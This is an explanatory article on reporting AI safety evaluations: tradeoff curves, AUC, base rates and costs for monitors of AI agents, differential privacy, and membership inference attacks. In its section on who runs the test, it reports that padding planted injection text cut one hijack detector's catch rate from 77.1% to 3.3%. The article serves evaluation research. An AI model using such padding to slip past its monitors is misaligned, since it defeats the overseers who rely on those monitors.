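# Tradeoff curves or single scores: how to report AI safety evaluations

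## What is a tradeoff curve, and what does a single score leave out?

A safety evaluation of an AI system measures how well some protection works. It might test whether a chatbot keeps refusing dangerous requests when users try to trick it, or whether an agency can publish statistics without exposing the people in its data. Most evaluations report the result as one number. For chatbots, it is usually the attack success rate, the share of an attacker's goals (or of attempts) that succeed. Detectors get an accuracy score, and private data releases get a parameter called epsilon. One branch of privacy research instead describes protection with a whole curve. The curve comes from older statistical work on detection, where it applies to any method that sorts cases into suspicious and innocent.

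### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Suppose a program monitors an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as e-mail or a web browser. The monitor reads each of the agent's actions and gives it a suspicion score. Somebody picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every action that scores above it. Bad actions are called positive cases and benign ones negative cases, a usage that comes from medicine, where a positive patient has the disease.

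The monitor can go wrong in two ways. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of positive cases that it misses. One minus the FNR is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of positive cases it catches, also called recall, sensitivity or power in other fields. Each rate is a share of one class. An FPR of 1% means that one benign action in a hundred sets off an alarm, but the share of alarms that are false may be far higher than 1%.

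A lower threshold catches more bad actions but also flags more benign ones, so each threshold has its own pair of error rates, called its operating point. In *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) build a curve from these pairs by lowering the threshold from its highest setting, where the test flags nothing and FPR and TPR are both zero, to its lowest, where it flags everything and both are one. In their example, a setting in between catches 31% of the positives and wrongly flags 5.4% of the negatives. Plotting TPR against FPR for every setting gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Plotting FNR instead of TPR flips the curve vertically and gives an error tradeoff curve, which contains the same information.

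Strictly, an error tradeoff curve gives the lowest FNR that any test could reach at each FPR. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) distinguishes this ideal curve from the curve of a particular detector, which can at best match it. A better detector using the same evidence might come closer to the ideal. For a monitor's owner, the gap is only lost performance, but it becomes a security question when an attacker runs the test.

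The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises the curve in one number, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for guessing. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) makes a reasonable case for it. The AUC is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It has a built-in baseline of 0.5, and it stays fairly steady when the mix of positives and negatives in the test set changes. The paper still advises against relying on AUC alone.

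### Two monitors compared

Suppose two vendors offer monitors, A and B, to a service whose agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them bad. The figures are invented.

| FPR | False alarms a day | Bad actions A catches | Bad actions B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 60 | 5 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 70 | 50 |
| 10% | about 100,000 | 80 | 95 |

An evaluator can compute an AUC from three points by joining them with straight lines and adding lines to the two corners, where the monitor flags nothing and where it flags everything. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes this as the way to draw a curve from measured data. There is also a practical reason to use straight lines. An operator who tosses a coin for each action to choose between A's strict and middle thresholds will on average catch 65% of bad actions at an FPR of 0.55%, which is the point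 halfway along the line between them. B's AUC is about 0.95 and A's is about 0.88, so a buyer who ranks by AUC picks B.

Now suppose the service has enough staff to review 0.1% of benign actions. A then catches 60 real incidents among 1,060 alarms, about one in 18. B catches 5 among 1,005 and misses the other 95. The AUC obscures this difference because more than nine-tenths of each monitor's area lies to the right of the 10% mark, where staff would be reviewing more than 100,000 harmless actions a day. The area up to 0.1%, the only part this team can use, adds 0.0003 to A's score and less to B's.

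B may still be the better choice for some services. If an alarm only triggered an automatic check that used few resources, a service could tolerate an FPR of 10%, where B catches 95 bad actions and A catches 80. The two curves cross at an FPR of about 6%. One curve dominates another when it is at least as good at every point, so every user prefers it however they weigh false alarms against missed bad actions. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett argue that a classifier can be called better without specifying its use only if it dominates. They plot three classifiers and show that a different one is best under each of three limits on the FPR.

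Real monitors behave like this too. In an exploratory run in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), one monitor's AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918 while the share of bad cases it caught at its alarm threshold rose from 78% to 81%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested one released monitoring prompt on two language models, using recorded agent sessions in which an attacker had sometimes planted instructions. The AUCs were almost the same, 0.930 and 0.934, but under the prompt's own decision rule the first model flagged 17.3% of benign sessions and the second 3.8%, while both caught close to nine in ten of the hijacked ones. A buyer could not have predicted that difference from the AUCs, because an AUC does not specify where on the curve a product will operate.

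Reporting only one error rate is no better. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 3,010 samples of good and bad model behaviour. Each model gave yes-or-no verdicts, so it has a single operating point. Models with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). Ranking the models by miss rate would therefore partly rank them by how readily they flag behaviour as bad. Some models did worse than another model on both error rates, and a buyer can rule those out. Choosing among the rest requires a judgement about how bad each kind of error is.

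### What the base rate does

The base rate is the share of cases that are truly positive in the place where the test is in use, 0.01% for the invented service. A detector's ROC curve does not depend on it, so a laboratory can measure the curve on a test set that is half attacks. What the operator sees does depend on it:

true alarms : false alarms = base rate × TPR : (1 − base rate) × FPR

Precision is the share of alarms that are true. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes a hypothetical defence against impersonation on calls that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate conversations. If 1% of conversations are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. At a base rate of 0.1% the figure is 8.3%, and at 0.01% it is 0.9%. The defence and its AUC are the same in all three cases.

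Abbasi and colleagues found the same collapse in precision with working detectors. One detector with an AUC of 0.879 would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were hijacked. If only 0.1% were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%. They also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that included both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases, and no evaluation varied that share. An operator can infer very little about precision on ordinary traffic from precision measured on such a test set.

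Their data also show that a detector's false positive rate depends on which harmless sessions it is tested on. The same detector flagged 11.8% of plainly benign sessions but 38.7% of the "hard negatives", harmless sessions that look suspicious. At a 2% attack rate, precision was 0.117 with only the easy negatives and 0.039 with only the hard ones. A tradeoff curve, like a single score, therefore can't be assumed to hold for a different mix of harmless sessions.

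Accuracy, the share of all cases that a test gets right, is most misleading when positives are rare. Provost and Fawcett give the example of classes in a ratio of 999 to 1, where a rule that always names the common class scores 99.9%. In the invented service, a monitor that never flags anything makes 100 mistakes in a million and scores 99.99%. Monitor A at its strictest threshold makes 1,040 mistakes and scores 99.90%. Choosing by accuracy would therefore mean switching A off and letting all 100 bad actions pass. Yet *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed three 2024 conferences with the help of a language model, found that accuracy was the most common metric for two-way classifiers at two of them, followed by AUC.

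*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that catch invented citations, points out that the tool with the higher ratio of TPR to FPR has the higher precision at any given base rate. At the strict threshold, the ratios for A and B are 600 and 50, so A's precision is higher. But ranking tools by precision doesn't always give the order a user cares about, because precision doesn't count the bad cases that get through.

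### Putting a price on errors

Expected cost brings both errors into one figure. Write π for the base rate, C_miss for the cost of a missed bad case and C_alarm for the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per case is then

π × C_miss × FNR + (1 − π) × C_alarm × FPR

Provost and Fawcett use this formula to choose between classifiers. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. The table gives the total harm from errors in a million actions, counted in false alarms, for the service as described and for a second service where 10,000 of the million actions are bad.

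| Setting | A, 100 bad | B, 100 bad | A, 10,000 bad | B, 10,000 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags at all | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| FPR 0.1% | 5,000 | 10,500 | 401,000 | 951,000 |
| FPR 1% | 13,000 | 15,000 | 310,000 | 510,000 |
| FPR 10% | 102,000 | 100,500 | 299,000 | 149,000 |

With 100 bad actions, the cheapest choice is A at its strictest threshold, and an owner of B would save money by switching it off. With 10,000, the best of these thresholds for both monitors is the one with an FPR of 10%, and B costs half as much as A, although neither curve has changed. Changing the costs has the same effect as changing the base rate. With 100 bad actions, A's best threshold moves from an FPR of 0.1% to 1% once a miss costs more than about 900 false alarms, and B at 10% becomes the cheapest option once a miss costs more than about 3,600.

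Provost and Fawcett restate the rule as a slope. Each additional percentage point of FPR must add at least (1 − π) × C_alarm / (π × C_miss) points of TPR. For the first service, that minimum is about 100 points. A's curve yields 600 points of TPR per point of FPR up to the 0.1% mark and only 11 after it, so the owner should stop there. B's curve never reaches the minimum, since it yields at most 50. For the second service, the minimum drops to about one point, so the owner should go much further to the right. The main practical argument for publishing curves is that the evaluator can measure them without knowing any user's C_alarm or C_miss, and each user can then apply their own slope.

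Many organisations will not assign a cost to a missed attack, so they cannot use a cost ratio. Instead, they fix the highest FPR their reviewers can handle and choose the monitor with the highest TPR within that limit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares misuse monitors this way. It avoids the F1 score, a common blend of precision and recall, because F1 shifts with the share of harmful cases, which is much higher in a benchmark than in real use. However, the paper sets its limit at an FPR of 10%, which would allow about 100,000 false alarms a day on a million daily actions. A monitor could therefore do well within that limit and still be useless to the service in the example.

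Any single score depends on how much each kind of error counts, whether or not its user chose those weights. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy amounts to expected cost with both errors weighted equally, which in criminal sentencing would count a wrongful imprisonment the same as a wrongful release. The AUC averages over many cost ratios. Following the statistician David Hand, they show that, for well-calibrated scores, the weights in that average come from the distribution of the detector's own scores, so the assumed cost of a miss in effect depends on the detector. If a user knows only that the right cost ratio lies in some range, they still propose averaging the cost, but just over that range.

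*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) rejects the curve as well. It argues that ROC curves do not coherently inform treatment, because their rates start from the patient's condition instead of the test result. A doctor with a test result needs the probability that the patient is ill, whereas the TPR is the share of ill patients that the test would flag. The objection is right about a curve on its own, and it also applies to someone reviewing an alarm. It is much weaker once the user adds a base rate and costs, since the formulas above turn the two rates into precision and expected cost. But the base rate is often unknown. *HALLMARK* could only loosely estimate the frequency of invented citations from published incidents. Ho and colleagues recommend giving precision over a plausible range of base rates, which seems honest in that case.

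### Who runs the test

So far, the defender has run the test and wanted low error rates. In privacy research, the adversary runs the test and the defender wants his error rates to be high. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) describes a data holder, Sasha, who has a secret bit and publishes a number that depends on it. An adversary, Aditya, tries to work out the bit from the number. Like a monitor, he can raise a false alarm or miss, and the error rates of his best possible tests form a tradeoff curve. Adding more noise to the number moves his curve closer to that of blind guessing, but makes the number less useful. Differential privacy guarantees that the curve stays above a stated floor.

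Unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a finished model. When the purpose is data removal, the evaluation has the same structure, with an attacker testing whether the model still bears traces of a record that should be gone. In watermark detection, the tester is again the defender, a developer who hides a statistical mark in AI-generated text or images and later checks for it.

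| Setting | Who runs the test | What the defender wants | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Attacker | High error rates | Infers whose data went in |
| Data-removal unlearning | Attacker | High error rates | Looks for traces of deleted data |
| Watermark detection | Defender | Low error rates | Edits the content to remove or fake the mark |
| Monitoring | Defender | Low error rates | Disguises bad actions as ordinary ones |
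| Jailbreaking | A judge scores each attempt | Low success even after much effort | Keeps trying |

An AUC near 0.5 is therefore good in the first two rows and bad in the next two. Whoever runs the test also picks the threshold. A company with a monitor can choose the part of the curve that its reviewers have time to review and ignore the rest. A data holder can't do this, because the attacker runs the test. One attacker may want a few near-certain identifications and another a long list of likely ones, so the attacker's errors have to stay high along the whole curve. An average over the curve could hide a part where they are low.

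An attacker can change the input to a defender's test, and a tradeoff curve measured on unaltered cases doesn't show how the test performs when that happens. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text that the attacker had planted in each session. With the threshold unchanged, one of their detectors caught 3.3% of attacks, down from 77.1%. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still have fooled the agent, so the figures show how fragile the detector's score is, but not how much damage a real attack would do.

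Jailbreaking, the practice of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, fits the scheme least well because the attacker doesn't have to limit false alarms. An attacker usually loses little when a prompt fails, and the next one may work, so the natural curve plots success against effort, measured in attempts, compute or time. Error rates matter again if the developer puts a filter in front of the model, because the filter is a detector with a threshold and will turn away some harmless users.

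## Why can a guarantee be stated as a curve?

Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to whatever a data holder publishes. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), Dong, Roth and Su use the example of the average cholesterol level in a group of patients. If the data holder publishes the exact average, anyone who knows every patient's level but one can work out the remaining level by subtraction. With noise added, the same data can produce many different outputs, so each possible dataset has its own probability distribution over outputs. An attacker has to tell two such distributions apart, and statisticians already had a theory that uses a curve to describe how well anyone can do this.

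### The attacker's test

Two datasets are called neighbours if they are identical except that one contains an extra record, say Alice's. (Some definitions replace her record instead of removing it, but the argument is the same.) The attacker sees one noisy output and must decide which dataset it came from. If he decides that Alice's record is present when it isn't, he makes a false positive. The opposite mistake is a false negative.

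*A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024) assumes that this attacker has the output and knows exactly how likely it was under each dataset. Few real attackers know that much. The randomised procedure that produces the output is called a mechanism, and a mechanism that defeats this attacker will also defeat every weaker one.

A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

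P[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

The data are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the noise. When δ is zero, adding or removing Alice's record can change the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε.

Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, turned the δ = 0 case into a limit on the attacker's test. Let E be the outputs that lead him to name Alice. Their probability is his TPR if she is present and his FPR if she is absent, so his TPR is at most e^ε times his FPR. Writing the TPR as 1 − FNR gives one inequality, and applying the same reasoning to the outputs that lead him to clear her gives another:

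e^ε × FPR + FNR ≥ 1

FPR + e^ε × FNR ≥ 1

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) extended this to any δ by replacing the 1 on the right with 1 − δ. It also proved the converse, that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every possible test on every pair of neighbours obeys both inequalities. The limit on error rates is therefore equivalent to the privacy guarantee.

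At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who accepts an FPR of 1% can reach a TPR of at most 2.7%. Zawacki and Abed (2023), in *The Symmetric alpha-Stable Privacy Mechanism*, add the two inequalities together and find that the error rates must sum to at least 2/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1 that minimum is 0.54, compared with 1 for blind guessing. They remark that it is often easier to choose the lowest error rates one can accept and solve for ε than to pick ε directly. Large values of ε guarantee very little. At ε = 8, the inequalities allow a TPR of 99.97% at an FPR of 1%, although a particular mechanism may do much better than its ε requires.

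### The tradeoff function

The two inequalities draw a floor made of straight lines under the attacker's error rates. Dong, Roth and Su allow the floor to have other shapes. Their tradeoff function T(P, Q) is the ideal error tradeoff curve for telling two distributions P and Q apart: T(P, Q)(α) is the lowest FNR of any test whose FPR is at most α. A mechanism satisfies f-differential privacy if

T(M(S), M(S′)) ≥ f

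at every α and for every pair of neighbours. The privacy parameter is now a whole function f, and a higher curve means more privacy.

The curve f can never rise above the diagonal 1 − α, because an attacker can always achieve an FNR of 1 − α by ignoring the output and naming Alice with probability α. It must also be convex, meaning that it never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points, because the attacker can toss a coin to choose between two tests, as the operator of monitor A could between two thresholds.

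Randomised response, an old method for sensitive survey questions, gives a curve that can be worked out by hand. Each respondent gives the true yes-or-no answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. An attacker who believes every answer has an FPR of 25% and an FNR of 25%. To get an FPR of 1%, he can act on a random 4% of the "yes" answers, but his TPR then falls to 3%. His best curve is two straight lines, one from an FNR of 1 at FPR 0 to the point where both rates are 25%, and the other from there to an FNR of 0 at FPR 1. This mechanism has e^ε = 3, so ε is about 1.1, and its curve lies exactly on the floor set by Wasserman and Zhou's inequalities. Because this mechanism reaches the floor, no higher floor holds for every ε-differentially private mechanism.

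### Why the likelihood ratio test is the best test

The tradeoff function is defined over all possible tests, which nobody could try one by one. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933 with a lemma that identifies the best test at any given FPR. The test uses the likelihood ratio of an output, which is the output's probability with Alice's record divided by its probability without it. The result is positive for Alice's record if the ratio is above some threshold, negative if it is below, and decided by a weighted coin toss if it is equal. *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi, 2025) restates the lemma for privacy.

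An attacker with an FPR limit of 1% chooses the outputs on which he will name Alice. Each output he adds raises his FPR by its probability without Alice and his TPR by its probability with Alice. He gets the highest TPR by starting with the outputs that have the highest likelihood ratio, which is the probability with Alice divided by the probability without her. If he left out an output with a high ratio and included one with a low ratio, he could replace part of the low-ratio output with part of the high-ratio one and catch Alice more often at the same FPR. The coin toss lets him include the last output only part of the time, so that his FPR is exactly 1%.

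Lowering the threshold traces out the whole curve, and its steepness at each point equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold. A mechanism with δ = 0 caps this ratio at e^ε for every output, so the curve is never steeper than e^ε. In the survey example, the ratio is 3 for a "yes" and 1/3 for a "no", which matches the steepness of the two lines.

### The (ε, δ) curve and the Gaussian curve

Written as a tradeoff function, the (ε, δ) guarantee is

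f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε × α, e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − α)}

The curve starts at 1 − δ instead of 1, so an attacker who never makes a false accusation may still catch Alice with probability δ. Sarwate and colleagues point out that a mechanism could publish one complete record, chosen at random from n, and have a δ of 1/n, so data holders choose a δ far below that. The curve falls with slope −e^ε until the two error rates are equal, then with slope −e^(−ε) until it reaches zero at an FPR of 1 − δ.

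Gaussian noise, which follows the normal bell curve, produces a smooth tradeoff curve. Let the sensitivity be the most that one record can change the published figure, and let μ be the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Measured in units of that standard deviation, the output in the worst case follows a normal distribution centred on 0 without Alice and on μ with her. Higher outputs have higher likelihood ratios, so the best test is a simple cutoff. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An FPR of α puts the cutoff at Φ⁻¹(1 − α), and the attacker misses Alice whenever the output falls below it even though her record is there:

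f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

For μ = 1 and an FPR of 1%, the cutoff is 2.326. With Alice's record, the output is centred on 1, so the cutoff is 1.326 above the centre. Φ(1.326) is 0.908, which means the attacker misses her 90.8% of the time, so his TPR is at most 9.2%, however much computing power he has.

| μ | Highest TPR at FPR 0.1% | Highest TPR at FPR 1% | Highest TPR at FPR 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
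| 0.1 | 0.14% | 1.3% | 11.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.48% | 3.4% | 21.7% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 46.4% | 75.0% | 95.7% |

Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 basically non-private. These labels are judgements, and readers can use the rows of the table to make their own.

A Gaussian guarantee is equivalent to an infinite list of (ε, δ) guarantees, one for each ε, with

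δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

A mechanism with μ = 1 satisfies (1, 0.127), (2, 0.021) and (4, 0.00005), among other pairs. Each pair is true of the mechanism, but its straight lines touch the Gaussian curve at only a couple of points and run below it everywhere else. At an FPR of 1%, the three pairs limit the TPR to 15.4%, 9.5% and 54.6%, while the actual limit is 9.2%. Someone who knew only the pair (4, 0.00005) would therefore put the limit about six times too high. The main argument for reporting μ is that it determines the entire curve.

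### When one curve lies above another

Suppose two data holders publish the same statistic, one with μ = 1 and the other with twice as much noise, so that μ = 0.5. The μ = 0.5 curve is higher at every FPR strictly between 0 and 1. An attacker who has the μ = 1 output can add Gaussian noise to it and get an output with exactly the same distributions as the μ = 0.5 one. The attacker can therefore do at least as well with the μ = 1 output as with the μ = 0.5 output, whatever their goal.

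Degrading an output cannot lower the curve, because anyone holding the original could degrade it themselves and run the same test. David Blackwell proved the converse: if one curve lies on or above another everywhere, some randomised procedure turns the less private output into the more private one, even when the two mechanisms look nothing alike. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, was writing about sampling procedures rather than privacy. He called one experiment more informative than another if a statistician could do at least as well with it under every set of losses, and he showed that with two hypotheses this is equivalent to being able to simulate the other experiment from it. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, added that with two hypotheses all the methods of comparison he considered agree and can be stated in terms of the two kinds of error.

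This result makes dominance stronger than a visual comparison of two plots. An attacker would prefer the same output however likely he thinks it is that Alice is in the data, and however much he worries about making a false accusation. Everyone who wants to protect Alice therefore prefers the other output.

Su uses Blackwell's theorem to argue that any sensible privacy measure must be a summary of the tradeoff curve. He requires that the measure compare the two output distributions, and that processing an output never make it count as less private. If two mechanisms have the same curve, then by Blackwell's theorem either one's output can be processed into the other's. Neither can therefore count as less private, so the measure must give them the same value. I think the argument is hard to resist for anyone who accepts the two requirements.

 

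Summaries can still mislead. Rényi differential privacy, a popular variant, condenses the likelihood ratio into averages of its powers, one for each "order" above 1. Su cites a case where all these averages rate Gaussian noise as no more private than randomised response. Yet with ε and μ both equal to 1, the minimum sum of the attacker's two error rates is higher under Gaussian noise (0.62) than under randomised response (0.54). The Rényi comparison doesn't show that the two curves cross.

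### When the curves cross

Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Calibration Point*, study a crossing between two of the most common kinds of noise. Both mechanisms publish a figure that one record can change by at most 1. One adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, so μ = 1. The other adds Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, with a scale of 1. The formulas for the two curves give these limits:

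| FPR | Highest TPR, Gaussian noise | Highest TPR, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 38.9% | 27.2% |
| 30% | 68.3% | 69.3% |

Laplace noise protects Alice much better against an attacker who needs to be nearly certain. Gaussian noise protects her slightly better at false positive rates between about 24% and 39%. Because each is better in some range, Blackwell's theorem implies that neither output can be turned into the other by further processing.

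To compare the two kinds of noise, Kaissis and colleagues compute the attacker's lowest average error at each base rate, which here is the probability he gives to Alice's presence before he sees the output. This is the expected cost formula with both errors weighted at 1. At a base rate of 50%, his error is 30.9% under Gaussian noise and 30.3% under Laplace noise, so Gaussian noise is better by about half a percentage point. Below a base rate of about 40%, Laplace noise is better, and its advantage grows to 3.4 percentage points near 27%. Laplace noise of this scale caps the likelihood ratio at e, about 2.7, so an attacker who starts below 27% will think Alice's absence more likely whatever he sees, and the output is useless to him. Gaussian noise has no such cap, so an extreme output can occasionally change his mind.

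Different costs would also shift the preference. Any single number must rank Gaussian noise above, below or level with Laplace noise, and each ranking is wrong for some attackers. Kaissis and colleagues propose choosing the mechanism with the smaller worst-case regret, which here is Laplace noise, with a regret of at most 0.005. That rule is reasonable for a data holder who knows nothing about the attacker, but it compares only privacy. The Laplace noise in this example has twice the variance of the Gaussian noise, so it makes the published figure less accurate.

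### Repeated releases

Data holders rarely publish just one figure, and training a model on private data can involve thousands of noisy steps. Privacy researchers call the combined effect composition. In the f-differential privacy framework, the attacker's evidence is the full list of outputs, and the combined tradeoff function describes how well he can tell apart the two distributions over such lists. For Gaussian guarantees, Dong and colleagues show that the result is again Gaussian, with

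μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₙ²)

A hundred releases at μ = 0.1 therefore give μ = √(100 × 0.01) = 1. At an FPR of 1%, the attacker's highest TPR rises from 1.3% after one release to 9.2% after a hundred. If all the releases answer the same question, it rises because the attacker can average the answers, which cuts the noise to a tenth. The formula also covers later analyses that depend on the results of earlier ones. Protection still runs out eventually. Nine hundred such releases give μ = 3 and a TPR of up to 75% at the same FPR.

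Pairs of ε and δ don't combine as neatly. The simplest rule adds up the epsilons and the deltas, which is safe but pessimistic. Kairouz and colleagues found the exact limit for repeated (ε, δ) mechanisms, and it takes a whole set of pairs to describe it. Dong and colleagues illustrate the loss with ten releases at ε = 0.316 each. At an FPR of 1%, the limits on the TPR work out as follows:

| How the ten releases are combined | Highest TPR at FPR 1% |
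|---|---|
| Adding the epsilons (ε = 3.16) | 23.6% |
| Smallest ε for δ = 0.001 (ε = 2.89) | 18.1% |
| Gaussian approximation (μ = 1) | 9.2% |
| Exact curve | 8.4% |

The Gaussian approximation works for the same reason that sums of many small random quantities tend towards a bell curve. Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for privacy. When many releases each leak a little and none dominates, the combined curve approaches a Gaussian one, whatever noise the individual releases used. A data holder who wants a strict guarantee has to account for the approximation error, which Dong and colleagues also bound.

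General curves are harder to work with. Fernandes and colleagues say a significant drawback of f-differential privacy is that it lacks simple composition laws outside specific mechanisms, and they derive new laws for operations such as random sampling and hidden random choices. Computing the exact best ε for a combination of different (ε, δ) mechanisms is also intractable in general, so practitioners have to approximate with either approach.

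### What the theory needs

All these results start from two well-defined probability distributions. A data holder has them because she designed the noise and can write down how likely each output is under any dataset. Without randomness there is nothing to bound, because a procedure that always gives the same answer for the same data either gives identical answers for two neighbouring datasets or lets the attacker tell them apart every time.

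The guarantee also requires a bound over all tests and all pairs of neighbours. The likelihood ratio gives the bound over tests, and sensitivity extends it to all pairs because it measures the largest change that any one record could cause. The guarantee covers only the effect of one person's record, so a study that links smoking to lung cancer may still reveal something about Alice's health if she smokes, whether or not she took part. For a group of k people, a Gaussian guarantee weakens from μ to kμ. A household of four under μ = 0.5 has only the protection of μ = 2, where an attacker with an FPR of 1% can reach a TPR of 37%.

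An evaluator who attacks a finished AI system usually can't give such a guarantee. Nobody can write down the distribution of all harmful requests or of all the ways an agent might misbehave, and testing a handful of attacks doesn't establish a bound over every attack. The evaluator can still plot the error rates of the attacks she tried, but another attacker may do better, and no theorem limits by how much.

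## What did privacy research learn by looking past single numbers?

Researchers usually measure how much a trained AI model leaks about its training data by attacking it. In the standard test, called membership inference, the attacker gets a record and access to the model and guesses whether the record was in the training data. A correct guess can itself be harmful. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that Alice's record was in the training data also learns her diagnosis. For years, most papers summarized these attacks by their average accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members, or by their AUC.

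### A 60% attack that identified nobody

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that these averages measure the wrong thing. In their main example, they trained a network to classify 25,000 small photographs from a standard collection called CIFAR-10 and kept another 25,000 as non-members. Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of its error, on the images it sees, so the simplest attack labels an image a member if its loss is below a threshold. This attack was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But at an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was 0%, while guessing would have reached 0.1%.

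The attack was most confident about the images with the lowest and highest losses. It was right only 48% of the time about the 1% with the lowest loss, which it labelled members, but every time about the 1% with the highest loss, which it labelled non-members. Some photographs are so easy that a model gets them right whether or not it has seen them, so a low loss is weak evidence that an image was in the training data, while a very high loss is good evidence that it wasn't. The attack's 60% accuracy came from recognising images that were not in the training data, which doesn't harm anyone's privacy.

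Carlini and colleagues also compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A always correctly determines whether each of a particular 0.1% of people is in the data, and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. The two attacks have the same overall accuracy. But in a training set of a million people, A exposes about a thousand of them with certainty, while each of B's guesses is barely more reliable than a coin flip. The AUC does little to distinguish the attacks either, since A's is barely above 0.5.

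A few certain identifications are also useful to an attacker. Some attacks extract training data by having a model generate a large amount of text and then using membership inference to pick out the memorised passages. Missing a passage does the attacker little harm, but each false positive mixes invented text with the real training data. An accuracy score weights these two errors equally, which is wrong for this purpose.

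Carlini and colleagues then built a stronger attack, LiRA, based on the likelihood ratio test. The attacker trains many "shadow models" on random halves of similar data, so that each image is in the training data of half the models. For each image, the attacker fits one bell curve to the confidence scores of the models trained on it and another to the scores of the rest, then checks which curve better explains the target model's score. This corrects for how easy each image is to classify. The table compares LiRA with four older attacks on CIFAR-10.

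| Attack | Average accuracy | TPR at FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all images | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Classifier trained on shadow models' outputs | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Separate threshold for each image | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Confident guesses about unusual images only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Among the older attacks, the ranking by accuracy is almost the reverse of the ranking by TPR. The attack that targets unusual images makes no confident guesses about nine images in ten, so its average accuracy was bound to be low.

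The paper recommended publishing the whole ROC curve with logarithmic axes, and adding the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, as a summary. On ordinary axes, the region below an FPR of 0.1% takes up a thousandth of the plot's width. Logarithmic axes give each tenfold step the same width, so a reader can see what happens between 0.001% and 0.01% as easily as between 10% and 100%.

### How far the practice has spread

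By 2026, this way of reporting was common but not universal. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) describes a recent consensus on using the TPR at an extremely low FPR. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) makes this measure the primary standard for privacy audits. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, 2026) recommends logarithmic curves and uses the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% to compare training methods. In its tests, randomly cropping, flipping and otherwise altering the training images cut LiRA's TPR from 19.56% to 0.18%, and the model also became more accurate.

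Researchers still use the older metrics alongside the TPR at a low FPR. *AutoMIA* (2026) compares attacks by AUC in its main text and leaves the TPR at an FPR of 5% to an appendix. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) reports accuracy, precision, TPR, FPR and AUC, but fixes no low FPR. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) headlines both the AUC and the TPR at an FPR of 1%, and *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) reports the same two figures together with accuracy. "Low" therefore ranges from 0.001% to 5%, a factor of 5,000, and results at the two ends are hardly comparable. Differences in test size explain some of this range. With 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% means 25 false accusations, and 0.001% means a quarter of one. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System*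 (2025) recommends reporting the TPR at FPRs of 0.1% and 1% only where the test set is large enough to estimate it.

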